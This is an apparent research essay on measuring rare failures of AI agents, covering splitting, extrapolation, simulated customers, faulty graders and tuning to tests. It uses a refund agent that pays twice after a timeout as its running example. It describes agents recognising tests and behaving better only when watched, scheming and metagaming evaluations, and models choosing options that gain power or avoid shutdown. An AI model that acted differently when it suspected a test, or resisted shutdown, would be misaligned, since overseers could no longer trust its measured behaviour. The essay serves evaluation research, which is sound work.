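2. Start 25 new runs from each of the 40 saved states. In 50 of these 1,000 runs, the agent makes a third payment. Save those states as well.
3. Start 20 new runs from each of the 50 saved states. In 50 of these 1,000 runs, the agent makes a fourth payment.

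The estimated failure rate is 4% × 5% × 5%, or 1 in 10,000 refunds attempted during an outage. Multiplying this by the share of refunds that fall in an outage gives the rate in ordinary use. The test took 3,000 runs and produced 50 examples of the failure, whereas 3,000 plain runs of the outage would have a 74% chance of producing none. If all the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 25%, and plain sampling would need about 160,000 runs to match it.

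But the 1,000 runs in the second stage aren't independent, because they all descend from 40 histories. If only three of those histories involve the kind of customer who provokes a third payment, the result depends heavily on how many such customers appeared by chance in the first stage. The tester can measure this effect by repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results.

The new runs are branching rollouts, so the harness has to restore each saved state completely. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to simulators of communication networks, describes storing a checkpoint whenever a run reaches the next level, with everything the simulator needs to restart. A faithful replay should also reuse the original random numbers, but in splitting, the 25 copies of a state must each draw new ones, or they will all do the same thing.

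Splitting doesn't help with the lost confirmation, because the loss is a single random draw with no intermediate levels. The shop would force the loss to occur and use splitting only for what the agent does afterwards.

Many failures of language models also lack an obvious score. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect score for an unfinished run would be the probability that it eventually ends in failure. At the start of the run, that probability is the number the tester is trying to estimate. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning a measure of closeness to failure from data, using the internal states of a model trained to recognise unsafe content. It aims to estimate the rate of safety violations per conversation turn in a population of users, a chosen share of whom are malicious.

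### Splitting with language models

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a simplified problem introduced in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Given random inputs and a model that always picks its most likely next word, the task is to estimate how often the model picks one particular word.

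Splitting requires small changes to the surviving cases, which are hard to make in text because there is nothing halfway between two words. Parulekar and Liu therefore change the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to calculate the next word. The score is how far the target word is ahead of the most likely other word, and the event occurs when the score reaches zero. At each level, the method discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest and shifts the copies at random, rejecting any shift that takes a copy back below the level.

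The tests used models with one, two and four layers, and 256 words with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over the input text often found no input that triggered the rarest words, so it estimated their probability as zero. An older method that recombines parts of different activations never gave an estimate of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words. The splitting estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities but varied more.

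The best method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method did best because it usually overestimated. Wu and Hilton had earlier found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from activations. But Parulekar and Liu point out that this comparison first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. An estimate of zero matters more to a tester than it did in that comparison, because it makes a dangerous model look perfectly safe.

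The method draws activations from a statistical approximation, so they may also not correspond to any real text. The probabilities treated as true are uncertain for the rarest words. They come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so a word with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times, which gives a relative error of almost 50%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for measuring how often a model produces an extremely long or repetitive reply. RareTrap applies splitting to complete replies and needs no access to the model's internals. A fixed formula turns a list of 200 random numbers into each 40-token prompt, so the method can vary a prompt by changing the numbers slightly. It sets the levels as it runs, each at the length that the longest 10% of replies reached.

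One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. In the first batch of 1,000 prompts, 10% of the replies reached 492 tokens. Of the replies to variations on those prompts, 10% reached 1,022 tokens, and in the next round 10% reached 2,243. In the last round, 23.3% reached 6,000. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233) gives an estimate of 2.33 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would produce fewer than one such reply on average.

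The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a formula, which few customers would type, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model to generate the prompts, the probability changed by up to two orders of magnitude, falling from 54.5% to 0.93% for one Nemotron model. They therefore describe the results as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They also claim accuracy only in the range where they had checked the method against plain sampling. The Claude estimate has a further weakness because RareTrap assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply. Claude ran with its usual random choice of words, so a prompt could advance to the next level by luck.

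### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The methods so far all try to make the failure happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close the model comes to failing in a small test and project from there. For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how high those will go:

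1. Convert each request's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, find S(ψ), the share of requests that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores.
4. For a deployment with n requests, find the score that one request in n should reach, by setting S(ψ) to 1/n. This gives ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.
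5. Convert that score back into a probability, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the upper tail approaches one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. Under this assumption, −ln p_n shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the refund agent has a one-in-a-million chance of paying twice in the worst of 100 sampled tasks, and a one-in-a-thousand chance in the worst of 1,000. The factor is then one half, so each tenfold increase takes the square root of the probability:

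| Number of tasks | Chance of a double payment in the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |

A shop that ran each of the 1,000 tasks once would almost certainly see no double payment, but it could still use the trend to see that it should expect double payments if it ran 100,000 tasks.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000. In the main experiment, the requests sought information about dangerous substances, and the researchers usually measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate. Forecasts of the worst case were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

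The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that those outside a factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a line to the top ten scores produced forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per request. Their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own weighted estimates of harm, and used the estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the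 other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the task was much easier because they covered only about twice as many requests as they were based on, and a random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

Extrapolation works only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the last point in the test, and for the refund agent it may not. A sample of 1,000 ordinary tasks will probably contain no lost confirmation. The ten highest scores would then all come from tasks in which the payment service worked normally, so the line through them can't be used to predict the risk when the service malfunctions. That risk jumps at the first timeout instead of rising smoothly towards it. The forecast would make more sense if the shop forced a timeout in every task, because the remaining differences between customers and orders might well be gradual.

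Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment requests come from the same source as test requests, but note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model and users may put it to new uses. Each deployment in the study was at most 1,000 times as large as its test, so that they could compare their estimates with real outcomes. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

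### From single replies to whole runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single replies, and the clearest demonstration over many steps is from driverless cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used recorded driving data to train the simulated vehicles around the tested car to make dangerous manoeuvres. Most moments in a drive pose no danger, so the team removed those from the training data and joined the rest. Importance weights then correct for how much more often the dangerous manoeuvres occur in the test than on the road.

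They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated vehicles added around it. They report that the method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Even the lower figure would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 275,000, although a crash rate among simulated vehicles is not the same as a death rate on real roads.

The table compares this with the tests on language models:

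| Source | What varied at random | What one run consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Other vehicles' manoeuvres | A drive of many steps |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's choice of words | One reply |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's choice of words | One text of up to 50 tokens |
| Parulekar and Liu | The input | One word |
| Eshra and colleagues | The prompt | One reply |
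| Jones and colleagues | The request, or the model's standing instructions | One reply or multiple-choice answer |

Jones and colleagues' experiments with standing instructions come closest to testing how agents behave. In these experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions, one of which would, for example, give it more power or keep it from being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But choosing an option in a questionnaire is very different from carrying out the action over fifty steps with real tools.

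For conversations of several turns, Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the weights of all the model's replies, with a simulated user answering them. They haven't tested it. The product of many weights is likely to vary wildly, as it did for old records of 50-step runs.

Feng and colleagues avoid much of this problem because the tested car always drives as it normally would, so its own decisions need no weights. The refund test with forced timeouts has the same advantage. Its weight has a single factor however many steps the agent takes, so the shop can use it now with a rented agent. None of the language-model experiments in the table demonstrates a shortcut for a rare choice that the agent makes by itself partway through a long task. If the new version pays again after 1 in 10,000 timeouts, the shop may have to run the 400,000 continuations.

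## Whether a simulated failure stands for a real one

Even 400,000 continuations would only measure how often the agent pays twice in the shop's test. The result applies to real customers only if the shop is right about how often timeouts occur, its simulated customers and payment service behave like the real ones, and its grader identifies double payments correctly. The result can also mislead if the shop has spent months adjusting the agent until it passes this test.

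### When the event rate is wrong

The shop multiplies the agent's 4% conditional failure rate by a timeout rate of 1 in 20,000. Suppose timeouts really occur in 1 of 4,000 tasks, five times as often. The agent then makes 10 double payments per million tasks, but the shop's calculation still gives 2. More test runs only make the wrong answer look more certain:

| Forced timeouts in the test | Estimated double payments per million (95% range) | Real rate per million |
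|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 10 |
| 2,000,000 | 1.99 to 2.01 | 10 |

An error of this size is easy to make with few records. A newer shop with only 60,000 past tasks might have seen three timeouts. Three timeouts are consistent with a timeout rate between about 1 in 97,000 and 1 in 6,800, so the failure rate could be from 0.4 to 5.8 per million, even if the 4% is exact.

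The older shop has two million records and about 100 timeouts, enough to estimate the timeout rate to within about 20% if the timeouts are independent. But payment timeouts often cluster during outages. If the 100 timeouts came from four outages of 25 each, the shop has observed only four independent events, and the true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of its estimate to two and a half times that estimate. Other people's bug reports can't make up for the small sample, since Iannillo and colleagues warn that theirs over-represent persistent faults.

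The shop can limit the damage from a wrong estimate by reporting the timeout rate separately from the agent's failure rate after a timeout. If the shop can accept 5 double payments per million refunds, and the agent pays twice after 4% of timeouts, the agent is good enough as long as fewer than 1 in 8,000 refunds time out. The shop can check that condition soon after release, because timeouts are 25 times as common as double payments. At a million refunds a month, it should see fewer than two timeouts a day if its estimate is right and about eight if the true rate is five times higher.

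### Events that no scenario covers

Like other banks, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) ran stress tests before it failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank". One chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, describes how poorly chosen scenarios contributed.

SVB held many long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. But its board's limit on interest-rate risk covered only a gradual fall of one percentage point over 12 months. When rates rose instead, the bank's interest income fell, though its models had predicted it would rise.

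SVB's main scenario for a loss of deposits was also too mild. Examiners complained in November 2021 that it unfolded gradually and relied on figures from banks that weren't comparable. A later version still assumed that much of the money would leave only after the first 30 days. The run began on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next morning.

The Federal Reserve's own scenarios had a similar gap. Nearly all modelled recessions with falling short-term rates, with exceptions only in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023). SVB was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024, as the regulator explains in a chapter on its rules, but with these scenarios an earlier test might not have helped.

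However, better scenarios would have helped SVB only if its managers had acted on them. The bank had hedges against rising interest rates but removed them in 2022. A second measure of interest-rate risk had exceeded its limits for years, and by the summer of 2022 an improved test of deposit withdrawals showed a shortfall of billions of dollars.

The refund shop could repeat the mistake made in SVB's gradual scenario by simulating the loss of only one confirmation at a time. In a real outage, many customers would be waiting for refunds at once, and more of them would complain. In the earlier example, the agent pays again after 40% of timeouts if the customer has complained twice, and never otherwise. If half the customers in an outage have complained twice, the conditional failure rate is 20%, not 4%. A test that measures the event rate and the conditional failure rate under normal conditions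 will miss that they rise together.

Old records can put a rough limit on how often failures come from causes the scenarios leave out. Suppose the shop checks its two million past tasks against its bank account and finds four double payments, all after timeouts. Since it found none from other causes, the rule of three limits those to at most 1.5 per million. That limit is nearly as high as the known rate of 2 per million from timeouts, and it applies only to the old agent under past conditions. But it covers causes that nobody listed, which forced timeouts cannot test.

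### Customers who are too easy

In many agent tests, a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' airline bookings and shop orders. The people received the same instructions as the simulated customers and talked to the same agent.

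The table shows how closely the best simulator resembled the people, and how closely separate groups of people resembled one another. A score of 100 means a perfect match:

| What they compared | Groups of people | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much information customers give at a time | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to the agent's mistakes | 93.5 | 87.6 |
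| The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Customers' ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The agent's success rate differed by about 12 percentage points on average between simulated and human customers, but also by about 8 points between groups of people. The gap in outcomes is much smaller than the gap in style, but it tends to go in one direction. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated customers as an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

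The important difference for the refund agent is that simulated customers seldom get frustrated. When the agent makes a mistake, they tend to quietly change their approach instead of objecting. If none of them complains twice, the shop will measure a conditional failure rate of 0% instead of 4%.

Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, models with greater general ability weren't reliably more realistic as simulated customers. Their human baseline also has a weakness. The participants were online workers paid to play a role, and a customer who is really waiting for $60 may be angrier than any of them.

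### Right on average, wrong in the tail

Most measures of realism compare averages, which can match even when the rare cases don't. Suppose 10% of real customers complain twice and the rest never complain, for an average of 0.2 complaints per customer. If 20% of simulated customers complain once and the rest never complain, the average is also 0.2. The simulator would get a perfect score on a comparison of averages, even though it has none of the repeat complainers who could make the agent pay twice.

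*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern with real models. Switching the language of τ-bench's simulated customers between English and Chinese did not clearly change the overall success rate, but it changed the rate at which one agent's runs collapsed by a factor of two to ten. Translating only the descriptions of the agent's tools had an even larger effect, cutting collapses from 9.8% of runs to 0.65%. The different text may have justified different behavior, and the effect of the customers' language reversed in a second set of tasks. Still, anyone who checked only the success rate would have missed the effect of the customers' language.

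The forecasts by Williams and colleagues were likewise good for most categories but had a few large errors, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

The shop should therefore check its simulator on the rare cases. It could take conversations with customers who complained twice, have the simulator write the customers' next messages, and compare these with the real ones. It could also have people play the customer in a small share of the forced timeouts, or check simulated failures for realism, as ToolEmu's reviewers did. Most simply, it can start from recorded timeouts, so that the simulator generates only what happens afterwards.

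### Alarms that are mostly false

Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and the grader catches that failure but also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the good runs. The grader will raise about 101 alarms, of which only one is real. A tester who counted every alarm as a failure would report a failure rate about 100 times too high.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

**p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

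where p is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the grader detects and f is the share of good runs on which it raises a false alarm. When p is much smaller than f, nearly all the alarms are false.

Stress testing makes this problem much smaller because it raises p. The table compares the ordinary test above with the refund agent's forced timeouts, assuming that the grader detects every failure:

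| | 100,000 ordinary runs | 2,000 forced timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1 | 80 |
| False alarms if f is 0.1% | 100 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 98% |
| False alarms if f is 15% | 15,000 | 288 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.007% | 22% |

A false-alarm rate of 15% is plausible. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a model grader with human raters. The two agreed 88% of the time overall, but the grader rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, sometimes because an accurate answer was not specific enough. A program that counts the payments leaving the shop's account should do much better, since it doesn't have to interpret text.

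If false alarms are few, a person can check every flagged run, since reading 101 runs is much less work than reading 100,000. But this doesn't catch failures the grader misses, because nobody looks at the runs it passed. To find those failures, the team has to review a sample of passed runs or plant known failures among them.

Model graders can be too lenient as well as too strict. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four of them with clinicians on 50 answers in which a medical AI should have expressed uncertainty. All four gave credit more often than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. A majority vote would not correct an error that all the graders share. The test was small, and the clinicians also differed from one another, but a shop that adds a second and third grader should still check them against real payments, not only against each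 other.

### Agreement can hide a useless grader

When failures are rare, how often a model grader agrees with people means almost nothing, though developers often use this figure to justify the grader. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, a grader that passes every run will be right 99,999 times.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

**κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)**

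Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The grader that passes everything has a κ of zero.

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts on pairs of replies from 21 model graders. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the graders agreed with people about 83% of the time, but κ averaged about 0.45. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That rate would give a κ of about 0.75, so it can't be the whole explanation. The 83% leaves out cases that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

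Norman and colleagues found that one grader, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992. Yet it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. The study did not test graders on agents' runs or rare failures, but a grader could be consistently wrong there too, for example by always mistaking a double payment for a successful retry.

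A change in the grader can also look like a change in the agent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of model versions on essay marking. The two versions in every pair differed in how severely they marked, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If the shop updates its grader between two versions of the refund agent, it should regrade the old runs with the new grader before comparing the versions.

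### A program that marked the wrong database

Graders that are ordinary programs also have faults. τ-bench compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce to decide whether the agent succeeded. To create the reference version, its grading function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version.

This doesn't affect scoring in τ-bench's own software, which computes a fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's harness scored each run again after it had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. The harness therefore compared the correct answer with itself, and an agent that did nothing but say goodbye would have passed the database check.

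Chen could not repeat the 4,320 affected runs exactly, because the models' providers don't guarantee that a model stays the same. Instead, Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on clean databases, without generating new model replies. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recording character for character. Runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

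The fault also distorted comparisons between agents:

| Agent | Success rate before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek dropped from first to third. Its original lead was too small to be meaningful, but both of the larger Qwen models were now clearly ahead of it on these 30 tasks. The table isn't enough to tell which of those two is better.

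A grader that passes everything is especially dangerous in a search for rare failures because it produces the result the developer hoped for. Chen found this fault only by testing the grader directly.

### Tuning the agent to the test

After an agent fails a stress test, the team will change it and run the test again. Repeating this can improve the score without making the agent any safer.

Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions, and every version still pays again after 4% of timeouts. The shop tests each version on 100 forced timeouts and keeps the best. There is an 84% chance that at least one version will make no more than one double payment, so the shop will probably believe that it has cut the failure rate to 1% or less. On a fresh set of timeouts, the chosen version will pay again after about 4% of them.

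The agent can also learn details of the test that are unrelated to the fault. If every test uses a $60 refund and the same error message, the developer may write an instruction that works only for that message. The agent will then start paying refunds twice again when the payment service changes the wording.

The evidence that this happens with agents' stress tests is mostly indirect. The driving planner PDM-Hybrid doubled its open-loop score by changing a part of its plan that never affected the car. Zhou and colleagues warn that optimising agents for simulated customers may make them worse with real ones, but they didn't train an agent to test this.

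The usual precaution is to keep some scenarios out of development and use them only for the final test. The shop should hold out whole families of scenarios, because a $40 version of a $60 case used in development is hardly new. Once a developer has looked at the failures and changed the agent in response, the held-out scenarios have become part of development, and the next release needs new ones.

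People can also improve a test result by changing the test instead of what it measures. By the end of August 2022, SVB's own test showed that the bank would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of stress. In October, its managers changed two sets of assumptions, which cut the calculated need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why, but objected that the bank's actual position hadn't improved. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says less conservative assumptions masked some of the risks.

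The refund shop could lower its calculated failure rate from 2 per million to 0.4 per million just by changing its estimate of the timeout rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000. The agent would still issue duplicate refunds as often as before. New data sometimes justify such a change, and it is easier to tell whether they do if the shop sets its assumptions before running the test and records any later changes.

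### Testing the harness

A developer can test the harness much like any other software, by giving it cases with known answers. For the refund agent's grader, four artificial runs would be a good start:

| Run | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent pays nothing but tells the customer that the refund is on its way | Fail |
| The agent pays once and receives a confirmation | Pass |
| The first payment goes through but times out, and the agent pays again | Fail |
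| The first payment fails and times out, and the agent pays again | Pass |

The last two produce identical transcripts, so a grader that gets both right must be checking the account.

Chen developed eight checks of this kind. Some use known answers, and others require, for example, that grading a run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the database unchanged. To test the checks, Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of a grader and tried each on three sets of tasks. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty version demonstrably behaved differently from the original. The checks caught 54 of these and raised no alarm on the repaired grader.

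All three misses came from the same faulty version, a grader that hid its own crashes. The check for crashes never found one, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. Because Chen wrote all the faults, the detection rate of 54 out of 57 doesn't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find. Chen also tried to apply the checks to a second, independently written benchmark but couldn't.

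A harness should be able to recreate failures that have already happened. The failures it can't recreate are unlikely to be a random selection, so they matter as much as the ones it can. With the random seed set once, Liu and Lu reproduced 38 of the 47 failed runs with fewer than 20 interactions, but only 4 of the 24 longer ones. When they reset the seed before each interaction, they reproduced 21 of the longer runs. A developer who discarded the failures that didn't replay under the first setting would have been left with mostly short, simple ones.

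The shop could test whether its scenarios anticipate real incidents by building them without looking at last year's incidents, then counting how many the scenarios cover. Reproducing a known incident doesn't show that anyone would have thought of it beforehand. If the scenarios cover 8 of 10, the best guess is that a fifth of incidents fall outside them, though with only ten incidents the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The shop could also use the two missed incidents to decide what kinds of scenario to add. The test works only if the people writing the scenarios don't already know about the withheld incidents, which may be difficult to arrange in a small company.

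**Simulating an agent already in use.** The shop knows its old agent paid twice after about 4 of 100 real timeouts. It can put the same agent through 2,000 simulated timeouts and compare the rates. If the simulated rate is 0%, something is wrong with the simulation or the grader. But four failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 10%, so the comparison can't detect errors that leave the simulated rate within that range. The shop should count the real double payments from its bank account, so that a fault in the test's grader can't affect both rates.

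All the checks so far use failures that have already happened, so a developer can keep adjusting the harness until it explains them. Publishing a forecast before release prevents this. Williams and colleagues' forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, and they write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Without a recorded forecast, the error would have been easy to overlook or explain away.

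The refund shop should publish both parts of its forecast, the timeout rate and the agent's failure rate per timeout, as well as the total. At a million refunds a month, it expects 50 timeouts and 2 double payments. If it sees 250 timeouts and 10 double payments, the agent is behaving as the test predicted, but the forecast timeout rate was too low. If it sees 50 timeouts and 10 double payments, the timeout rate was right, but the agent is failing five times as often as in the test. One month is enough to notice an error that large, because the chance of 10 or more double payments when the true average is 2 is about 1 in 20,000. A rate only double the forecast would probably take several months to notice.

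## Agents that can tell they are being tested

An agent may fail more often in real use than in a test because it recognised the test and behaved better. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose the refund agent pays again after 4% of real timeouts but always checks the first payment when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the shop's forced timeouts as tests, the shop will measure a conditional failure rate of 0.8%.

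Tests of rare events are especially vulnerable because the agent may recognise the very cases in which it would otherwise fail. In the earlier example, double payments happen only in the tenth of timeouts where the customer has complained twice. If only these customers' conversations look staged, the agent will recognise 10% of the tests, but the measured failure rate will be zero. Discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test wouldn't help, because that would remove the same conversations.

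A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in deployment. The model may misbehave because it believes that nothing it does in the test has consequences, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench*.

### Do dramatic or tidy scenarios look artificial?

It seems plausible that agents would recognize a dramatic or suspiciously tidy scenario as a test. The evidence partly supports this, though most of it comes from models judging finished transcripts, not from agents in the middle of a task.

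*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes 50 audits per condition that tested whether a model flatters its users. The researchers gave Petri's auditor a tool for writing messages like those of real users. A judge then mistook the auditor's first message for a real one in 47% of comparisons, up from 23%, but the complete conversations looked no more realistic. The judge still often cited the harmful subject matter and a neat narrative arc in its reasoning.

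When the judge mistook the real conversation for the test, it still often cited harmful content but rarely cited a neat arc. Tidiness therefore seems to be a sign of an artificial conversation, while drama makes real conversations look artificial too. The strength of drama's effect may depend on the model, since Kissane and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro less suspicious of real but harmful conversations than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

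If an agent mistakes real emergencies for tests, it may behave equally well in both, and the measured failure rate would then be correct. The rate is wrong only if the agent suspects a test more often during tests than during real events. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models the opening messages of real harmful conversations, and the models mentioned a possible test in only about 1% of their replies.

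*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* lists the reasons Claude gave for suspecting it was being tested, in evaluations of whether a model secretly works against its instructions. One reason, cited 31% of the time, was an "unnaturally comprehensive scenario with all elements needed for a perfect test case". A refund test could have the same problem if one short conversation contains two complaints, a timeout and a convenient tool for checking payments.

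But routine tasks can look artificial too. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had an auditor recreate 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message, then asked the tested model whether the original or the recreation looked more realistic. Even with the best single technique, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the recreation less than 20% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This measure, the realism win rate, may be too generous, since *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that it often makes tests look more realistic than the same models' direct ratings do.

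None of these studies examined a plain technical fault such as a payment timeout. A timeout is undramatic, so the hypothesis may matter more for the angry customer than for the timeout.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways, which can give very different answers:

- **Detection.** They show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test.
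- **Stated awareness.** They search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested.
- **Effect on behaviour.** They change how test-like a situation seems to the agent, or what it believes about being tested, and check whether it acts differently.

A high detection rate doesn't show that the agent behaved differently. The detector is asked whether a run is a test and has the whole run to judge from, whereas the agent was not asked and had to act partway through. An agent can also recognise a test without having any reason to change course. For example, a model that recognises a maths competition problem will probably still try to solve it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it.

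Williams and colleagues measured detection and stated awareness in GPT-5.2. The model worked on real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and conventional tests, and separate calls to GPT-5.2 then examined the transcripts. They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone oversees or scores the work:

| What GPT-5.2 worked on | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned a test of the model's conduct | Metagaming |
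|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

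The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its near-perfect detection rates are therefore weak evidence about whether dramatic scenarios reveal that they are tests. The real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

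Nearly all the stated awareness in the 15 scheming tests came from one test. It supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those 6,000. In eight of the other tests, the model never mentioned it. The detector recognised at least 99.6% of the runs from every scheming test, so its output is almost no help in predicting which tests the agent will remark on.

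The replayed conversations were close to the real ones on all three measures, which is good evidence for replay. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, whereas in a forecast it would continue an older model's. The match may also be worse for agents that use tools, as it was in GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks.

### Ranking models by how well they spot tests

The earlier standard work on detection is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham and colleagues. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. According to Li and colleagues, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work.

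EvalDetectBench, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, updates this. It contains 413 transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use, of which 243 in total show agents at work and the rest are chats. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, chosen because they bring out that model's ability best. Li and colleagues report these scores for 12 models:

| Model | Score |
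|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
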